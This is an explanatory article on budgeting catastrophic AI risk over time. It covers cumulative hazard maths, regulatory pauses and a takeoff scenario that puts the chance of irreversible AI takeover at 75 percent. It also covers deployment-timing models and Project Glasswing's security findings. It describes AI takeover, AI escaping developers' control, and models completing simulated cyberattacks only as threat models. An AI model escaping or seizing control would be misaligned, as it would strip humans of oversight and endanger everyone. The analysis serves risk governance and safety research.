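# Spending a catastrophic AI risk budget over time: early risk, declining ceilings, near misses and exhaustion

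## What does it mean to spend a catastrophic AI risk budget over time?

A catastrophic AI risk budget is a limit on the total probability of catastrophe that a society, or a regulator acting for it, will accept from artificial intelligence over a stated period. Catastrophe here means an irreversible event, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Under a budget of 5 percent over 20 years, society would accept a one-in-twenty chance of such an event during that period in return for whatever the technology brings. No jurisdiction appears to use such a budget.

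Developers spend the budget whenever they do something that carries some risk of catastrophe, such as training a more capable model or keeping an existing one in operation. With the same total budget, a regulator could permit more risk in the early years and less later, or the reverse. The timing matters if what people do in one year changes how dangerous the next year is. Comparing these plans requires a way to combine risk over time, because the probabilities for each year can't simply be added together.

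### Hazard and cumulative hazard

Risk over time is usually described by a hazard, which is the chance per month or per year that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month that lasts a year. The probability of catastrophe within that year is about 11 percent, slightly less than the 12 percent obtained by adding the monthly figures, because each month's hazard applies only if catastrophe has not already happened. By the start of the twelfth month, the chance that it has already happened is a little over 10 percent.

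The exact relation follows from multiplying chances of survival. Over a short stretch of time dt, the chance of survival is 1 − λdt, where λ is the hazard. The chance of surviving a whole period is the product of all those factors, and as the stretches become shorter the product approaches e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the period. The probability of catastrophe is what remains:

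P = 1 − e^(−H), and in the other direction H = −ln(1 − P).

Risks from successive periods can therefore be combined by adding their hazards, but not their probabilities. Two periods that each carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe carry a 75 percent chance together, not 100 percent. In cumulative hazard, the same sum is 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386, which converts back to 75 percent. For small risks the two measures are nearly equal, so adding percentages causes little error. For large risks they differ more, and a hazard can exceed 1. A hazard of 1.20 a month, for example, means a probability of about 70 percent that catastrophe occurs within the month.

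### Budgets, ceilings and schedules

A risk ceiling is a cap on the hazard in any one month or year. Safety regulation mostly uses such ceilings. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the British nuclear rule that a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. Neither figure limits total risk. If airlines fly twice as many hours, the aviation rule permits twice as many expected failures.

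A ceiling on AI risk would behave the same way. A constant hazard of 1 percent a month produces about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe after one year and 70 percent after ten, without anyone breaking the rule. A budget, by contrast, caps the total but doesn't limit the risk in any single month. Under a 5 percent budget with no ceiling, one company could use up the whole allowance in a single training run.

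A 5 percent budget corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.95), or 0.0513. Spread evenly over 20 years, that permits a hazard of 0.0513 / 20, or about 0.26 percent a year. A front-loaded schedule assigns a larger share of the budget to the early years, and a back-loaded schedule assigns a larger share to the later years. In the table below, the front-loaded schedule puts 60 percent of the cumulative hazard into the first five years, and the back-loaded one puts the same share into the last five.

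| Schedule | Hazard per year, years 1–5 | Years 6–15 | Years 16–20 | Probability of catastrophe by year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.26% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Front-loaded | 0.62% | 0.14% | 0.14% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5% |
| Back-loaded | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.62% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 5% |

All three schedules reach the same 5 percent. If a regulator fixes each year's hazard in advance, the order of the hazards doesn't affect the total, although a catastrophe would tend to come sooner under the front-loaded schedule. The order affects the total only when one year's activity changes the hazard in later years, for instance because researchers learn from the models they build.

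### Where the idea comes from

An early version appeared in 2016 in *Risk Contracts*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The proposal, which its author called a crackpot idea, was to treat the risk of destroying the world as governments treat carbon emissions, with tradeable permits under a global cap. Each holder would start with an allowance, in the post's example a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of destroying the world, and subtract the probability that each of their actions would destroy it. Holders who sold part of their allowance would subtract an extra amount to cover the chance that the buyer broke the terms. Anyone who created a new intelligent agent would have to give it a share of their own allowance.

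The author had AI in mind. If each AI system builds a successor and passes on a fixed fraction of its risk allowance, every generation has to be safer than the last. If one unit of safety work cuts a successor's risk by a constant factor, the work needed for each generation grows linearly, and the total grows with the square of the number of generations. In the comments, the author suggested an initial cap of 10⁻¹⁵ for each person alive in 2016, which is less than eight in a million for about 7.5 billion people.

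Commenters raised objections that apply to any later scheme as well. One pointed to Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed despite sophisticated risk models, and argued that people who price risk by a model take less risk inside the model and more outside it. Another doubted that anybody could measure a probability of world destruction as small as 10⁻¹², to which the author replied that reliable upper bounds would do. This commenter also attacked the subtraction. Seven rounds of Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver, counted one at a time, use up 7/6 of a life. Counted as one event they carry a 72 percent chance of death. (The same commenter held that survival ought to restore the allowance, which is a separate dispute.)

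The author answered that the difference is negligible for small probabilities, which is true at 10⁻¹² but not at the levels some forecasters now give for AI. Using cumulative hazard avoids the problem at any probability. One pull of the trigger has a cumulative hazard of −ln(5/6), or 0.182. Seven pulls add up to 1.276, which converts to a probability of 72 percent however the pulls are grouped. The objections about measurement are harder to resolve.

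Proposals for risk limits on AI reached policy debate in 2024, when 16 companies at the AI summit in Seoul promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In a paper published shortly afterwards, Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked what such a threshold should measure. At the time, companies relied on capability thresholds, which are model abilities that trigger extra safeguards. A risk threshold would instead state an acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that a system not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than some number of percentage points.

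The paper judged risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk were unreliable and a hard limit would reward companies for producing low ones. It recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. Its risk thresholds also apply mainly to single high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A company that stays under the limit each time can still accumulate a large total risk over many decisions, which a budget is meant to limit.

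### State hazard and step hazard

How much of the budget a given pace of development uses up depends on where the danger comes from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent in it, while a step risk comes from moving to a new condition. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with the distinction, though it notes that some mentions predate the book. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid impact, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because the period is longer, and its clearest example of a step risk is AI.

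For Bostrom, state risk came from living in the world before superintelligence, with its asteroids and other dangerous technologies, and step risk came from the arrival of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post about his book, he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable largely because he judged the state risk to be low relative to the step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the trade-off. Delay gives people more time to work on making the new systems safe, which could reduce the step risk, but state risks keep accumulating.

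More recent risk models apply the distinction within AI development itself. State hazard is then the danger that accrues for as long as models of a given capability exist and operate, since a system in use for longer has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that the cumulative hazard of going from one capability level to another has two parts, leaving aside anything people learn along the way. The first is the state hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, and the second is the sum of the step hazards, which does not depend on how fast development goes.

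Suppose developers plan ten advances with a step hazard of 0.002 each, and operating the models carries a state hazard of 0.001 a month. If the advances take 20 months, step hazard and state hazard each contribute 0.020, for a total of 0.040. If they take 40 months, step hazard stays at 0.020 but state hazard doubles to 0.040, and the total rises to 0.060. A complete pause in advances stops step hazard for as long as it lasts, but state hazard keeps accumulating at a rate set by the capability the models have already reached.

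On this arithmetic alone, going slowly spends more of the budget. Slowing down can reduce total risk only if the extra time lowers the hazards themselves. The mechanism usually proposed is safety knowledge, the accumulated methods that lower the hazard of present and later models. The arithmetic also assumes that the hazard of each step doesn't depend on speed. A developer who rushes an advance plausibly runs more danger than one who tests at every stage, but a model of this kind can represent that difference only through the amount of safety knowledge available when the advance comes.

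### The worked scenario

The most detailed numerical treatment of these quantities starts from *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The proposal lists ways the American government could slow the most advanced AI work. It illustrates one of them with a takeoff period that begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover.

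The same example has three leading companies and risk-based regulation. Outside assessors with access to each company estimate its risk for a coming period, and the government enforces a limit, such as 1 percent a month. Under this regulation, the chance of takeover falls to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The US lead, meaning how long it can delay before China catches up, is about a year. The group puts the raw gap in capabilities at only four to eight months, but expects Chinese progress to slow if American companies stop producing models and methods to copy.

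These five figures are judgments, which the AI Futures Project offers as examples. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. It also acknowledges in a footnote that a takeover is hard to date. The date could be when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or much later, when a billion people have died. Assessors who chose different points would report different probabilities for the same company.

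Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned the judgments into a model in several working papers dated November 2026. Capability in the model is an index, F, that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. Safety knowledge is a stock, S, that grows with research. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of a model with capability F, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and the pace is how fast capability rises. The last factor does most of the work in the results. Because S multiplies both hazards, and the baseline version assumes that knowledge never goes out of date, anything researchers learn early lowers the danger of every later model by the same proportion.

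In the model, a company at full speed puts half of its computing power into making its AI systems more capable, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. Total computing power doubles every six months, and the AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, so progress starts slowly and ends fast. The capability index reaches its halfway point only after about 15 months. Gan assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the second half of the index, which covers the last three months. By the conversion given above, the probability of catastrophe is about 29 percent in the first 15 months and, if none occurs by then, about 65 percent in the final three.

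The remaining number is how much safety research reduces later hazard. Gan notes that nobody has measured this, and derives it from the 40 percent figure. He treats the regulatory regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research continuing at its usual share and computing power held constant. He then solves for the research productivity that lowers the probability from 75 to 40 percent, which works out to one month of safety research removing 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Over the 12 months, the later cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a probability of 40 percent.

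The scenario's most important parameter is therefore based on the AI Futures Project's opinion of regulation and Gan's choice to represent regulation as an early pause. Someone who expects the regime to achieve less would also have to assume that safety research is less productive. The scenario also assumes that hazard at full speed is split equally between state hazard and step hazard.

In the scenario, a full-speed takeoff uses a cumulative hazard of 1.386, 27 times the 5 percent budget, and the regulated version uses about ten times the budget. By the model's formulas, a full-speed takeoff would exhaust the budget in its seventh month, well before the dangerous part begins.

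Other forecasters give far lower figures. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over before 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These figures cover different periods and events, so they are not strictly comparable with a probability for an 18-month takeoff. Even so, if the risk at full speed were 5 percent, it would just fit the budget. In the paper on racing companies, Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also runs the model at 25 percent. In that run, the same proportional cut in cumulative hazard lowers the probability under regulation to 10 percent.

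Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of catastrophe risk. Gan is the sole author of the papers, which are working papers, and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts. Gan reports having checked all the output. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on agreements between countries, uses the same takeoff model, so agreement among the papers does not independently confirm any of them. All the totals cover only the takeoff period. The baseline assumes that danger ends when the period does, for instance because very capable AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If that assumption fails, the true totals are higher.

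## Can accepting more risk early reduce the total?

Accepting more risk early can reduce the total if doing so removes a larger amount of risk later. A company might train a strong model sooner than caution alone would suggest, then use it to repair software before attackers have anything as good, or to work out how to control its successors.

### The two-period test

Suppose the hazard is 0.01 in the current period and 0.04 in the next, for a total of 0.05. A faster plan would double the current hazard to 0.02 but produce defences that reduce the later hazard. The total falls only if those defences remove more than 0.01, a quarter of the later hazard. If they remove half of the later hazard, the total falls to 0.04 and the probability of catastrophe drops from 4.9 to 3.9 percent. If they remove only a tenth, the total rises to 0.056 and the probability to 5.4 percent.

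In general, the investment pays when

f × A > Δ,

where A is the hazard that lies ahead, f is the fraction of it that the investment removes, and Δ is the exposure that the investment adds.

Whether early risk reduces the total depends as much on the amount of hazard ahead as on the quality of the defence. At the start of the takeoff scenario, the cumulative hazard to come is 1.386, so an extra 0.01 of early hazard breaks even if it removes 0.7 percent of the rest. For someone who expects only 0.0513 to come, which would use up a 5 percent budget, the same 0.01 has to remove almost 20 percent. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have more reason to accept early risk to build defences, although they also have more reason to stop and do safety research instead.

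The fraction f includes only protection that the slower plan would not have delivered in time. If researchers would have developed the same defence before the second period anyway, the faster plan removes none of the later hazard. The fraction can be negative if early progress helps attackers more than defenders. The faster plan adds early risk whether or not the defence works. When hazards are small, its benefit is the average reduction over possible outcomes, so a one-in-three chance of removing 60 percent of the later hazard counts as removing 20 percent, which would fail the test in the two-period example.

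*Differential technological development*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2015, is an early application of this reasoning to AI. The author asked how much extra danger from AI arriving sooner would cancel the benefit of spending fewer years exposed to other risks. The inputs came from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, with 5 percentage points of that from AI.

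Spread evenly over 85 years, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year. The author assumed that safely developed AI would make the other risks negligible, so getting it a year earlier would avoid that much risk. This equals 3.29 percent of the risk from AI, so speeding up by a year reduces total risk if it raises AI risk by less than 3.29 percent. For example, if 20 more years of research would halve AI risk, each lost year of research adds 0.125 points, slightly less than the 0.16 avoided.

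The answer depends heavily on how dangerous AI is compared with everything else. If AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, speeding it up by a year reduces total risk only if doing so raises AI risk by less than 0.12 percent. Under the same assumption about research, the increase would be 2.5 percent, about 20 times that limit. Speeding up stops reducing total risk once AI is roughly half as dangerous as everything else. The author had little confidence in the survey figures and pointed out that risks from future technologies are unlikely to be spread evenly over a century.

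### When to deploy a dangerous AI for protection

GiveWell's calculation compares one speed-up with no speed-up. Damon Binder's 2021 model is about how long to wait before deploying a superintelligent system. In the model, humanity can deploy the system at any time. If the system is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developers intended, it protects humanity from every other threat. If it is misaligned, everyone dies. Waiting makes the system safer but leaves humanity exposed for longer to background dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

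Let μ be the background risk of extinction per year, and q(t) the chance that a system deployed at time t is misaligned. Humanity does well if it survives the wait and the deployment then succeeds, which has a probability of

W(t) = e^(−μt) × [1 − q(t)].

The best time to deploy is where a little more waiting no longer raises W. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−q′(t) = μ × [1 − q(t)].

The left side is the yearly fall in deployment risk, in percentage points. The right side is the background risk of one more year, reduced slightly because surviving the year doesn't help if the deployment then fails. This reduction hardly matters when q is small, so the rule is to wait as long as another year lowers deployment risk by more than that year's background risk, and to deploy once it doesn't.

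In Binder's example, deployment risk falls by 10 percent of its current value each year, and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. When deployment risk is 20 percent, a year's work removes about 2 percentage points, far more than the background risk adds. At 1 percent, it removes only 0.1 points, the same as the background risk. The exact threshold for deployment risk is μ / (r + μ), where r is the annual rate at which deployment risk falls and μ is the annual background risk. In this example, it is 0.001 / 0.101, or just under 1 percent.

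If deployment risk starts at 20 percent, humanity would take about 30 years to reach that threshold. Background dangers would add about 3 percent during the wait, bringing the total risk to about 4 percent, compared with 20 percent for deploying at once. A long delay is therefore the better choice in the model with these inputs. But as long as the background risk never falls to zero, deploying eventually is better than never deploying, however dangerous the system, because never deploying makes extinction certain in the long run.

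The threshold for deployment is higher for anyone who faces more danger than humanity as a whole. By the same formula, a government that sees a 1 percent chance a year of its own destruction would deploy at a risk of about 9 percent. As a result, a technique that makes a system safer may increase the total risk. If researchers publish a technique that cuts deployment risk from 12 to 8 percent, the threatened government would deploy, although humanity's interests would have required it to wait until the risk was about 1 percent.

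Binder's model assumes that a successful deployment removes all later danger, which is the most favorable case for accepting risk early. If danger continues afterwards, early deployment prevents less of it. It is disputed whether anything would remove all later danger, and Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have studied a version of this question for technological progress in general.

### Bostrom's advice for people alive today

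The threshold rises steeply if the harm from waiting is people's own deaths instead of human extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is better compared to risky surgery for a patient with otherwise fatal heart disease than to Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

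The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40. The cut-off depends heavily on the size of the benefit, and would fall to 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years.

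When safety research steadily reduces the risk, the question becomes how long to wait. Bostrom sets mortality at 2.5 percent a year before launch and 0.07 percent after a successful one. The launch threshold is

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the two mortality rates and r is again the rate at which the risk of launching falls. This is nearly Binder's formula, with ordinary mortality in place of extinction risk. If launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 19 percent, compared with Binder's 1 percent. Most of the gap comes from treating everyday deaths as the cost of delay.

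The table applies Bostrom's formula to several rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at which launching becomes best | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
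| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when research progresses at an intermediate rate. If launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point while 2.5 percent of people die of other causes, so waiting isn't worth it. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, waiting is very worthwhile, but only for a short time. At rates in between, research reduces the risk fast enough to justify waiting but takes years to make the risk low enough to launch.

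These results also depend on other assumptions. Giving less weight to distant years favours a later launch, because the centuries of extra life count for less. This effect can reverse if life after a successful launch is much better than life now. Aversion to gambling with one's life also favours waiting. Extra concern for the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, since people who are old or seriously ill can't wait for better odds.

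Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, is technically ready to deploy. The second is a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. During the first phase, safety researchers work without the system that will matter most. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom assumes that safety work during the pause advances very fast for a few weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year, then brings diminishing returns.

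Under those assumptions, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. It can also be worth hurrying through the first phase to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In another version, researchers periodically run safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. Launching early after repeated passes and waiting longer after failures then works better than fixing a launch date.

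Bostrom's argument for hurrying to AGI is the weak point when applied to a risk budget. In his main model, AI can't cause a catastrophe until someone launches it, so reaching AGI sooner gives up some research time but adds no hazard of its own. A regulator would also have to count the risk from training and testing systems before launch against the budget. Bostrom does consider that near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading bioweapons. He models this as a doubling of background mortality, which slightly shortens the best pause.

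The plan also needs someone who can pause at the right moment. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, an early pause that looks pointless could discredit a later one, development could move to less careful countries, and continued hardware progress could cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, but notes that leads are currently a few months at most. If a regulator lets companies hurry because it expects a pause later, and the pause never comes, society has taken the early risk for nothing.

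### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Most of Bostrom's critics object to the person-affecting stance because they say it determines the answer in advance. If extinction is no worse than the deaths of the people then alive, and AI offers those people centuries of life, almost any gamble looks worthwhile. Critics add that living people care about more than their own lifespan, since they want their children to have good lives and many want humanity to continue.

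Bostrom has replied that he endorses the stance only as one possible part of a better view of ethics. He also argues that governments give far more weight to their present citizens than to people who might exist in the distant future. He thinks people's concern for their children, which favours delay, may roughly cancel out their concern for elderly parents, which favours speed.

These replies defend the paper as an exploration of one moral view, but they don't make its thresholds suitable for a budget meant to prevent human extinction. In the same paper, Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed very long delays could be best if future generations count and delay lowers the risk of extinction. In the example above, a society that gives those generations even moderate weight would choose a threshold well below 19 percent.

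Another objection concerns how the model counts deaths. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies has the same effect on average life expectancy as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. But it would leave survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares about the future at all should think the first is worse. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even when the numbers are the same.

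Critics also point to outcomes the model omits. A small group might control superintelligence and mistreat everyone else, which could be worse for them than death. Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, in which case far fewer people would die while waiting. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would favour a later launch, and his paper includes cases where mortality falls sharply before launch. But he doesn't expect such a fall soon, because new treatments need long trials and take time to reach most of the world. Another objection is that someone who recalculated every year might postpone the launch forever.

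### When safety research achieves nothing

Another argument for speed applies even if faster development brings no new defences. If safety research achieves nothing, slower development only adds state hazard. Gan proves this in the takeoff model for any rule that makes a company use a smaller, constant share of its computing power for capability research.

In the scenario, one such rule cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of the company's computing power and requires at least 25 percent for safety research. This lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. If the safety research is worthless, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 to about 80 percent. Another rule makes the company do its research with models that are 21 months old. This adds 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end of the takeoff, when the models in operation are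 most dangerous.

A 12-month pause near the start, however, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody learns anything from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves faster through the dangerous levels. Waiting adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, but moving faster later subtracts 0.201. The gain disappears for pauses that begin after month 12.8, when the AI model the company keeps running is already more dangerous. It could also shrink or reverse if rushing made each advance more dangerous, which the calculation leaves out.

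Speed helps here only because the scenario assumes the danger ends when the takeoff does. The result also reverses once safety research works well enough. Gan tried ten versions of the safety technology in which research does reduce hazard, and adjusted the limits on computing power for each. The limits lowered the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by between 15 and 71 percentage points.

### What early access has bought defenders

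The investment argument needs evidence that using strong models early produces defences that slower development would have missed. The best-documented attempt to produce such defences is in computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from the public, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before similar models became widely available.

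According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, the partners had already found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a previous Claude model. By October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* put the partners' total between April and July at at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners and includes vulnerabilities whether or not they were fixed.

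A discovered flaw remains a hazard until somebody writes a patch and users install it. Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic expected more patches because many reports were less than 90 days old, but said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

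The later figures are worse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's public ledger of findings. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September, while the number of fixes had risen by 15. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports because the reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

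The ledger probably understates the benefit. Anthropic says the ledger may miss patches that maintainers release without a public notice, and VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes on the ledger. Repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own products are a separate benefit. Even so, known flaws in open-source software have increased far faster than recorded repairs.

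Independent confirmation is limited too. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its data. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right about that, exclusive access gave defenders a smaller head start than Anthropic claims.

Some of the repair work didn't require the restricted model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool to its business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. They could move faster because they were fixing their own code. More engineers also help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* describes a project, backed by IBM and Red Hat with $5 billion and 20,000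 engineers, that fixed over 400 flaws in Java libraries between June and October.

Attackers can use the same abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. Anthropic warned of an interim period in which models find flaws quickly and people patch them slowly. Attackers used AI agents in May after breaking in through a flaw in a programming tool, according to research by the security company Sysdig, cited in a newsletter from the vendor HaystackID that is a fairly weak source.

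So far, VulnCheck has found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. This suggests the disclosures themselves have done little harm, but it doesn't show how many other flaws attackers have found with AI. The ledger also listed 1,670 duplicates in November, up from two in September. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find the same flaws when those flaws stay unpatched for long, and some of those people could be attackers. We can't compare the two sides' gains from these figures, so we can't tell even whether f is positive for cyber risk.

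### Limited access and wide deployment

Much of the defensive benefit came without a public release. Mozilla could repair Firefox once its own engineers had the model, and Firefox users needed only the update. The safety gains in Bostrom's second phase also don't require a public release, because they come from studying a system before its full deployment.

Restricted programmes can also grow. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join. CNA reported that in October the company created three levels of vetted access and reserved the least restricted for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and aircraft controls.

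Limited access leaves out some defenders, such as small organisations, which may face attackers who have similar tools. A wider release would help them, and it would also let developers learn how their models fail in ordinary use. The larger benefits of wide deployment, such as economic growth and better medicine, are mostly reasons for society to accept a risk budget at all. They count towards f only if they reduce the risk of catastrophe.

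A regulator should therefore apply the investment test separately to building a model and to releasing it widely. In the example with hazards of 0.01 now and 0.04 later, suppose that building a model and sharing it with vetted defenders adds 0.004 to the early hazard but removes 20 percent of the later hazard, or 0.008. The total falls from 0.050 to 0.046. A public release then adds another 0.006 and removes a further 5 percent of the original later hazard, or 0.002, which brings the total back to 0.050. A regulator who tested both steps together would find that they break even, and would miss that limited access alone reduces the total.

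Security repairs also address only part of the danger. Better software might make it harder for an AI system to escape its developers' control, but most of the protection in the takeoff scenario comes from AI safety research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but not a number a regulator could rely on. Without an estimate of how much hazard the research removes, a regulator can't tell whether building stronger models sooner would remove more risk than it adds.

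## When is it better to wait and do safety work first?

Accepting risk early makes sense only if it provides protection that developers couldn't get with less risk. Waiting may be less risky, because a developer can stop advancing, do safety research with the models it already has, and take the dangerous steps later, when each carries less hazard. In the takeoff scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate removes 64 percent of all later hazard, so an advance that would add 0.0020 to cumulative hazard today would add only 0.0007 after that year.

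Waiting also uses some of the budget, since state hazard keeps accumulating. A pause conserves the budget only if what researchers learn during it removes more hazard than the delay adds.

### The value of a month's pause

Gan derives a formula for this comparison, assuming that after the pause the company follows the path it would have taken without one, at the same pace and with the same share of computing power for safety research.

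Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead when the pause begins, w the hazard of standing still (state hazard only), and m the safety knowledge gained in a month. A short pause of d months adds about w × d to cumulative hazard. It also adds m × d to safety knowledge, which lowers every later hazard by about that fraction and so removes m × A × d. The hazard saved per month of pause is therefore

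v = mA − w.

This is the investment test f × A > Δ applied to waiting, with m as the fraction of later hazard removed and w as the added exposure. Binder and Bostrom make the same kind of comparison, but in their models the main downside of waiting comes from other dangers or from ordinary deaths, whereas here it comes from the AI models already in use.

At the start of the takeoff scenario, A is 1.386, w is 0.00235 a month, and m is 0.0861, the continuous rate that corresponds to a monthly cut of 8.3 percent. The knowledge gained in a month is worth 0.0861 × 1.386, or 0.119, and subtracting the exposure w leaves 0.117. A month's pause at the start therefore removes about 50 times as much hazard as it adds.

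Later months of the same pause save less, because each one removes a fraction of a smaller remainder. For a pause of δ months, the exact saving is

v × (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m.

For a 12-month pause, v is multiplied by 7.48, so the pause saves 7.48 × 0.117, or 0.875. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the 40 percent figure, so this result only reproduces that figure and is not independent evidence for pausing.

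The table applies the model's formulas to pauses that begin later.

| Month when the pause begins | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard removed by a month's learning (mA) | Hazard of standing still for a month (w) | Value of a month (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
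| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of pausing reaches zero at month 15.9 of the 18-month takeoff period. Most of the fall comes from the growing hazard of running the company's current model during a pause. By month 16 that model is far more capable, and running it for a month carries 37 times as much hazard as a month at the start. The rest comes from the shrinking amount of hazard left to reduce. About a third of the original hazard has passed by month 16, and knowledge gained then can't help with advances the company has already made. If danger continued after the takeoff period, knowledge gained late could still help reduce it, and late pauses would be worth more.

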